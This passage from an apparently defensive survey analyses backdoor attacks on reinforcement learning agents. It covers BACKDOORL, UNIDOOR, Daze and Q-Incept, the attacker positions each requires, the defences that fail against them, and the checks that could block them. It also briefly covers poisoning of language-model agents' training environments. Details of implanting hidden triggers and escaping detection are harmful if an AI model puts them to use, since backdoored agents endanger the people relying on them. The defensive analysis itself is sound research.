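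The researchers then tested InfrectroRL against SHINE and BIRD, two defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and fine-tune the policy to remove its effect. The table gives the average score after each defence.

| Game | TrojDRL, SHINE | InfrectroRL, SHINE | TrojDRL, BIRD | InfrectroRL, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 264 |

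In Pong, the worst possible score is −21. Both defences repaired the TrojDRL agents but not the InfrectroRL agents. One likely reason for the failure is that the first neuron on the hidden path outputs zero on ordinary screens, so further training on those screens provides no signal for changing its connections. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published performance, even with its official code and help from its first author, so SHINE is a less certain benchmark. But SHINE worked against TrojDRL in this test, so a faulty copy of the defence is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two attacks.

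### Are the privileges really reduced?

Vyas and colleagues say that both attacks need "significantly reduced adversarial privileges", which fairly describes how the attacker gains access. Neither attacker has to break into the victim's machines or edit the main training program. InfrectroRL also takes minutes of computing time, while training a network takes hours or days.

TrojanentRL is easier to deliver than TrojDRL, but a victim who installs it gives the attacker at least as much access. Its malicious buffer can read observations, actions and rewards, and it can write at least two of them. TrojDRL's weak attacker has about the same access. Because the buffer is code that runs inside the victim's program, its author may well be able to reach other parts of that program too.

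InfrectroRL's attacker knows much less than the others and never sees a reward or an episode. However, they have write access to every weight in the network, so they could replace the whole policy and control the agent's behaviour in every state. They have less information than TrojDRL's weak attacker but more power, so neither ranks above the other.

SCAB more clearly reduces the attacker's access. Its attacker can do only what an honest opponent could do, and the rules of the game limit both the size of the rewards and the form of the trigger. An attacker who controlled the simulator could reproduce everything the supplied agent does, but the supplied agent could not reproduce everything that attacker could do.

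### Total control of training

In BACKDOORL, a user hires a developer to train a policy, or downloads one the developer has already trained. The developer may depart from normal training in any way. The user can spot suspicious program code but cannot recognise a backdoor in a network's weights. Wang and colleagues applied this to games between two simulated robots, where the trigger is something the opponent does, in their case standing still.

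The developer first trains a policy to lose quickly. With the opponent's policy fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent task, and the developer reverses the sign of its reward R and adds a constant penalty c for each step:

reward for the losing policy = c − R, where c is below 0

This policy lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. Losing quickly matters because the network retains the trigger for only a limited time.

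The developer then combines the losing policy with a normal one, using a simple rule that switches to the losing policy once the trigger has appeared. A user could find this rule in the code, so the developer records games in which an agent follows it. An LSTM network is then trained to copy the agent's moves by behavioural cloning, which leaves no visible switch in the final network.

Reinforcement learning produces the losing policy, but the victim learns its policy by imitation, so the developer never has to make the target behaviour rewarding. In the two-path example, the developer could record a in Start and a+ in δ(Start), and the network would copy both regardless of reward bounds or future losses.

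The table gives the share of games the backdoored agent won, over 1,000 games per setting.

| Game | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged robots) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored agents won about as often as clean ones, except in Sumo, where clean agents won 35.5% of games. The trigger cut the win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, though not always through more defeats. In Run to Goal with humanoids, 69% of games with the trigger ended in a tie and the agent lost less often than before, although Wang and colleagues write that losses rose. Their baseline also comes from games between two normal players, so it does not show how a clean agent would react to an opponent that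 stands still.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 normal games weakened the backdoor in three tasks but did not remove it. Another 500 rounds of training changed the win rates by only about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger rarely appears in normal games and that training on them therefore does little to change the agent's response to it.

These results look modest beside an ASR of 99% in Atari, even though this attacker has far more control over training. One reason is that, after training, TrojDRL's attacker can put the trigger directly on the victim's screen, whereas BACKDOORL's must produce it through another robot's movements, and the victim must keep losing after those movements stop. Longer triggers made BACKDOORL's attack more effective. In Run to Goal with four-legged robots, the victim won 41% of games after a five-step trigger and 5% after a 100-step trigger.

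### Searching a finished policy for a backdoor

Someone who receives only a finished policy cannot inspect the rewards or records that produced it. Defences for this situation often assume the strongest possible attacker. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker has complete control of training, data and rewards, and they look for unusual patterns in the probabilities a policy gives to its actions. Backdoored policies varied more than clean ones in Breakout but less in Sumo. The method therefore needs measurements from clean play for comparison, which a user who has only the suspect policy may not have.

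Plan2Cleanse, a method from Chen and colleagues, searches for the trigger. It needs a simulator but no access to the policy's weights. It tries sequences of opponent moves and focuses on those that have made the policy perform badly. Against backdoors of the BACKDOORL type, it found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes in 99.7% of runs with humanoids and 94.6% with four-legged robots. An earlier method, PolicyCleanse, succeeded in about 60% of runs with each.

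Playing random moves uncovered a trigger in only 3% of the humanoid runs but in 59% of the runs with four-legged robots. A backdoor that random play can set off this easily might also show up in ordinary testing. Once Plan2Cleanse has found a trigger, it can detect similar moves and replan the agent's response in the simulator. This raised the humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3% and required about 2,000 simulated steps for each replanned action.

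## How realistic each level of access is

An attacker's position, such as having an account on the training server or maintaining a software library, determines which rewards or observations they can access and when. Some kinds of access that sound modest come only with positions that give the attacker much broader access.

### Positions an attacker could hold

| Position | Can read | Can write | When | Attack on training that it permits |
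|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor tamperer | The scene around the sensor | Part of the observation | While a physical agent trains or works | None shown for a fixed trigger and target action |
| Fellow agent | Its own observations, including the victim's visible moves | Its own moves | During episodes | SCAB |
| Simulator developer | Simulated states and the actions sent to the simulator | Returned states and executed actions | During episodes, by rules set before release | Daze |
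| Package maintainer | Whatever passes through the package | The same | Whenever the package runs | TrojanentRL, and in principle SleeperNets or Q-Incept |
| Cloud host | Everything on the rented machine | Everything on the rented machine | At any time | All attacks on rewards, actions and stored records |
| Malicious employee | Whatever the job requires | Often the reward code and the training environment | Before and during training | TrojDRL, and others with wider permissions |
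| Malware on the training machine | Whatever the compromised account can open | Whatever that account can change | Until someone removes it | TrojDRL, SleeperNets, Q-Incept and UNIDOOR |

An attacker who tampers with sensors can do little during most training, because a simulated robot has no physical sensors. Even on real hardware, the attacker may have access to only some of the robot's inputs, as in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*.

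Tampering with a sensor matters more after deployment, when someone has to show the agent the trigger. The attacker who poisoned the training may be unable to do this, especially if they developed a widely used simulator. Triggering the backdoor is easier in agents that take input from the public, such as trading programs that read market prices.

A simulator developer's access depends on which layer of software they supply. The attacker in the Daze paper supplies a physics engine, which never handles rewards. However, Rathbun and colleagues ran their Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher experiments on standard Gymnasium tasks, which return a reward with each observation. A malicious maintainer of those tasks could change both, and so would have at least as much access as TrojDRL's weak attacker.

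Employees can carry out an attack without breaking in. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives the example of an insider who adjusts a driving agent's rewards so that the car ignores stop signs when a certain sticker is nearby. An employee may also know the learning algorithm, the network's structure and the training schedule, which outsiders would have to guess.

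A contractor who runs the whole training has more access still. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who outsources training or downloads a trained model. The attack targets agents that must earn rewards while keeping a separate total for safety violations below a limit. The attacker estimates a safe policy and an unsafe one that pursues reward regardless of the limit, then changes the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so that the victim's network copies the unsafe policy when the trigger appears and the safe one otherwise.

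A victim who monitored only rewards might notice nothing even when the trigger is present, because the unsafe policy is supposed to earn at least as much as the safe one. As in BACKDOORL, the attacker does not have to make the hidden behaviour rewarding.

An attacker can also supply a component without having any access to the victim's training process. In *When the World Lies* (2026), the component is a pretrained world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The victim uses it to train a new controller on clean data, and the attacker later activates the backdoor by altering the observations. The paper contrasts this with earlier attacks, which assume that the attacker can modify the training loop. Simulator developers and package maintainers are in a similar position to the world model's supplier, since their code stays in use after they hand it over.

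### Does outer-loop access require more than inner-loop access?

Rathbun and colleagues treat inner-loop and outer-loop attacks as equally demanding in the SleeperNets and Q-Incept papers, but in the Daze paper they write that outer-loop attacks often require malware.

How realistic each level of access is depends on the attacker's starting position. The SleeperNets attacker has already broken into the server or desktop computer where the agent trains, and can see every observation, action and reward as well as the completed episodes. Someone who can change a reward while the program is running can generally change the stored copy too, so the two kinds of access are about equally demanding for this attacker.

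The Daze attacker is an outside supplier of the simulator. The simulator cannot retract a state after returning it, and the victim's program keeps the records. A developer could have the simulator save its state and simulate possible futures, but this would not reveal the rewards or the agent's later choices. The attacker would need a further break-in to get outer-loop access.

For a package maintainer, outer-loop access may be the easier kind to get. A malicious rollout buffer receives the completed records in order to store them, so its author does not need malware that searches the machine's memory. The same would apply to someone controlling a program that collects episodes on one machine and sends them to another for learning. Neither kind of access is therefore always harder to get than the other.

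| Position | Inner-loop access | Outer-loop access |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow agent | Yes, through its moves | No |
| Simulator developer | Yes | No, if the code keeps to its interface |
| Maintainer of a storage package | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Cloud host | Yes | Yes |
| Malware with sufficient permissions | Yes | Yes |

The condition in the second row matters because a simulator often runs in the same process as the training program. Code in that process can, in principle, read and change the program's memory, including the rewards and stored records. The interface specifies what the simulator should exchange with the victim's code but does not restrict it to that exchange.

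A developer still has good reasons to attack only through the simulator's interface. An attack like Daze works without knowing how the victim's program stores its data, and it contains no suspicious code that searches that program's memory. But the victim can be sure the developer is limited to the interface only by enforcing that limit, for instance by running the simulator on a separate machine or in a process with restricted permissions.

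The Q-Incept attacker's limits are harder to match to a real attacker's position. Rathbun and colleagues assume this attacker can edit stored records but cannot alter the simulator's source code. Malware that can edit the records could often alter the code too. The assumption is more realistic when the simulator runs on another machine or the agent trains on a real system.

Q-Incept also changes actions. Rathbun and colleagues had earlier said that this requires a stronger attacker and is easier to detect, but they were describing attackers who override actions during an episode. An attacker who is already editing the observation and reward in a stored record needs little or no extra access to edit the action too.

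### UNIDOOR and the replay buffer

Ma and colleagues assume that UNIDOOR's attacker can alter the victim's observations and edit the replay buffer. They call these assumptions less restrictive than those of earlier attacks because they require no particular training privileges, schedule, algorithm, network structure or network settings.

UNIDOOR may need less information than some earlier attacks, but this does not make its access easy to obtain. The attacker must reach the replay buffer, which could require deep access to the victim's machine even if the attacker knows nothing about the algorithm. The Daze attacker does not know the algorithm either, and cannot access the buffer.

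UNIDOOR also needs more than access to the buffer. To adjust its rewards, it has to estimate the current ASR by showing the trigger to the live agent and observing its response. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that outer-loop access alone does not allow this. They add that the test does not require changing the agent's actions or rewards, and that the attacker can run it infrequently. But an attacker who can write only to stored records could not run it.

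The attack's timing also depends on the training schedule. UNIDOOR compares the agent's progress with what the attacker expects at each point. In the experiments, Ma and colleagues assumed that the agent would learn the backdoor by halfway through training and its ordinary task by three-quarters of the way through. An attacker who did not know the length of training would have to guess these times. Other information is easier to find. CartPole's documentation, for example, gives a target score of 475, which the attacker can use to judge the agent's performance.

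Ma and colleagues describe four possible attackers:

- A manufacturer who builds a backdoor into an agent before releasing or updating it.
- An employee who tampers with the employer's agent.
- An outside contractor who trains the agent for the victim.
- Someone who downloads a trained agent, adds a backdoor through further training and uploads it again.

Of the four attackers, all but the employee carry out the training themselves, and none is an outsider who can access only the replay buffer. Ma and colleagues also assume that the contractor does not know the algorithm, the network's structure or the schedule, which is odd because the contractor runs the training.

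### TooBadRL's partial influence

In the TooBadRL paper, Li and colleagues describe an attacker who might compromise a data source or partly influence the training environment. This attacker knows the task's states, actions and transitions but not the network's structure or learning rate. The attack itself needs considerably more access than this:

| Step in the attack | Access it needs |
|---|---|
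| Wait until the agent's score stops improving | Read rewards |
| Vary the inputs to find which one affects the policy most | Query the current policy |
| Adjust the trigger's value by following the policy's gradients | Compute gradients through the policy network |
| Periodically replace the agent's action with a+ | Write actions before execution |
| Replace the reward when the agent takes a+ | Write rewards |

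In the third step, the attacker needs the policy network or a good substitute. Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy and do not explain how someone who only influenced the environment would obtain it. The attack requires roughly the same access as the full version of BadRL. A cloud host or an employee who works on the training program could carry out every step. A supplier of a physics engine could not, unless their code went outside its interface.

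The experiments show that the attack works with this access, but not that someone with partial influence over the environment could carry it out. The pseudocode is therefore better evidence than the description of the attacker for judging any claim about a weak attacker, because whoever carries out the attack needs access to every value the pseudocode reads or changes.

### Compromised software is not yet a backdoored agent

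Attackers have compromised machine-learning software in practice. In late December 2022, people who installed the nightly Linux version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, could receive a malicious package called torchtriton. Someone had uploaded it to the public Python package index under the same name as one of PyTorch's components. According to PyTorch's maintainers, it collected system information and files, including login keys, and sent them to an outside server.

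In December 2024, attackers exploited the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. Several published versions then installed a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines.

These incidents show that the package maintainer's position is realistic, and that an outsider can take it over. The malicious code stole data or computing power, which did not require changing what a model learned, so the incidents do not show that anyone has used this position to implant a backdoor in an agent. There appears to be no public report of a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent outside research. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a successful backdoor would leave the agent's ordinary performance intact, and a victim who found one might not publicise it.

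After an attacker compromises a package, the malicious code would still have to find the training data and change it without damaging the agent's performance. It would also have to keep running for long enough, since poisoning only one part of training was not enough in TrojDRL's Breakout experiment. The victim would then have to deploy the agent somewhere the attacker could show it the trigger. Stealing login keys requires none of this, so the number of compromised packages is a poor guide to how common backdoored agents might be.

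The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists control of training data, control of the model and control of source code as separate capabilities. In online reinforcement learning, control of training data and control of source code can overlap, because a simulator's source code determines the data that an agent will later generate. The simulator's developer can therefore poison that data without access to the victim's files.

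The use of outside suppliers may be growing. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that several start-ups were building training environments to sell to AI laboratories. It also cited The Information's report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. A supplier who provides both a task and the program that scores it can write rewards, unlike the developer of a physics engine. The reporting does not show that any supplier has tampered with an environment.

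*Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines a related risk for language-model agents, which developers often train on recorded examples of successful work. In one of its threat models, the attacker poisons the environment where the developer collects those examples but has no access to the recordings. This attacker needs to know what the agent can observe and which actions it can take, but not the model's weights. The training method differs from online reinforcement learning, but in both cases an outsider can influence the training data through the environment.

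### Which checks remove which access

No single check covers every position, because some attackers falsify the records and others falsify the events the records describe. The table lists six checks a victim could use.

| Check | Tampering it blocks or exposes | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward range check | Rewards outside the task's bounds | Changes within the bounds, and attacks that leave rewards alone | Experiments with SleeperNets and TrojDRL |
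| Comparing executed with stored actions | Swapped and rewritten actions | Forced actions, and false reports from a malicious simulator | Proposal without a test |
| Protected logs | Edits to records after the step | Tampering before the log entry | Proposal without a test |
| Isolated training machines | Remote intruders and some malware | Malicious software that the victim installs, and employees with access | Proposal without a test |
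| Reading simulator code | Visible tampering rules | Disguised rules, and installed programs that differ from the source | Recommendation without a test |
| Comparison with a reference simulator | False states and transitions | Changes to rewards or stored records, and faults that both simulators share | Proposal without a test |

The reward range check has the best evidence behind it. In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues showed that unrestricted versions of SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced out-of-range rewards in Qbert, and that both attacks were much less successful when restricted to the allowed range. Q-Incept passes this check. A stricter check would recompute each reward from the logged state and action. This would expose incorrect rewards even when they fall within the range, provided that the log is genuine and the attacker has not altered the reward code. In the Daze paper,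 Rathbun and colleagues suggest that such checks should be practical because rewards are single numbers and probably deterministic.

Comparing executed actions with stored ones would expose the records Q-Incept rewrites, but detecting the actions TrojDRL forces also requires a log of what the policy chose. The check works against Daze only if the simulator accurately reports which action it executed. A malicious simulator could execute a random action and report that it had executed the agent's choice.

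A protected log would prevent an attacker from changing stored records unnoticed. The training program could compute a digital fingerprint of each record when it is created, store the fingerprint on a separate machine, and check it again immediately before the learning update. This last check is needed because an attacker may edit a record just as the program draws it from the replay buffer, as Rathbun and colleagues did when they applied Q-Incept to DQN. However, if malware changes the reward before the program creates the fingerprint, the log will contain the false value and the check will not detect it.

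In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolated training systems, which would make it harder for an outside intruder to gain access. Isolation does not help if the victim installs a malicious simulator. Daze needs no outside connection during training, since its rules are already in the simulator's code. Isolation also does not protect a victim who rents the machine from a dishonest cloud host.

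Reading the simulator's code addresses this problem more directly, though Rathbun and colleagues warn that it is "not infallible". A trigger can look like a simulated sensor fault. Bright objects caused the depth camera on their real robot to report zeros across parts of the image, so an honest developer might deliberately add similar faults during training. Malicious code may also be absent from the public source, as in the Ultralytics incident, where the attackers added theirs during the build process. A victim can reduce this risk by building the program from the source they have inspected.

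A victim can test a simulator's behaviour without understanding its code by comparing it with a simulator they trust. They save a sample of states and actions from the actual training run, replay each one in the trusted simulator, and check whether the results match. The trusted simulator can be slow because it has to repeat only a small sample. In the Daze experiments on Qbert, the attacker inserted the trigger on 0.3% of steps and dazed the agent on another 0.12%. A random sample of 1,000 steps would contain about four of these altered steps on average, with about a 1.5% chance of containing none.

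This calculation assumes that the two simulators otherwise agree exactly, which is realistic for two copies of an Atari game but not for two physics engines. Small differences in how engines handle contact or friction can make a robot's movements diverge, and domain randomization adds more differences. The victim would have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, and an attacker could try to stay below that limit. Testing the suspect simulator before training would also be a weaker check than sampling the training run, because malicious code could behave normally for the first million steps.

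Another way to detect Daze would be to search for correlations between triggered states, dazed states and the target action. Rathbun and colleagues suggest this but expect false alarms to be hard to avoid, and they did not develop or test such a method.

### When the tampering has already happened

A victim who has a clean copy of the environment can also monitor the finished agent. Vyas and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper, which assumes that a malicious employee has altered the training environment and rewards but the user still has the original environment. Their agent crossed a small grid while avoiding squares of lava. The trigger was a group of lava squares arranged in a cross, a pattern that never occurred naturally even though lava was a normal part of the game.

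The researchers recorded the activity of 64 neurons in the agent's network during 10,000 clean episodes. They trained simple classifiers to recognise normal activity and raise an alarm when it changed. The classifiers detected up to 92% of episodes containing the trigger, with a false-positive rate of 3%. In a car, an alarm could hand control to a human driver.

False alarms would be a serious problem if triggers were rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, 100,000 episodes would include 100 with it. The monitor would flag 92 of those but also about 3,000 of the others, so only about 3% of its alarms would be genuine. The method also depends on a clean environment, which a victim of Daze may not have. Results from one small grid world are also limited evidence of how well it would work on a robot or car.

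A backdoor that an agent has already learned remains after the attacker loses access. Ma and colleagues trained backdoored agents for another million steps in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and another five million in Pendulum. This gradually reduced the attack success rate but did not eliminate the backdoor. A victim who discovers a malicious package or an intruder is therefore safer training a new agent from scratch with clean software than repairing the machine and continuing from the saved network.
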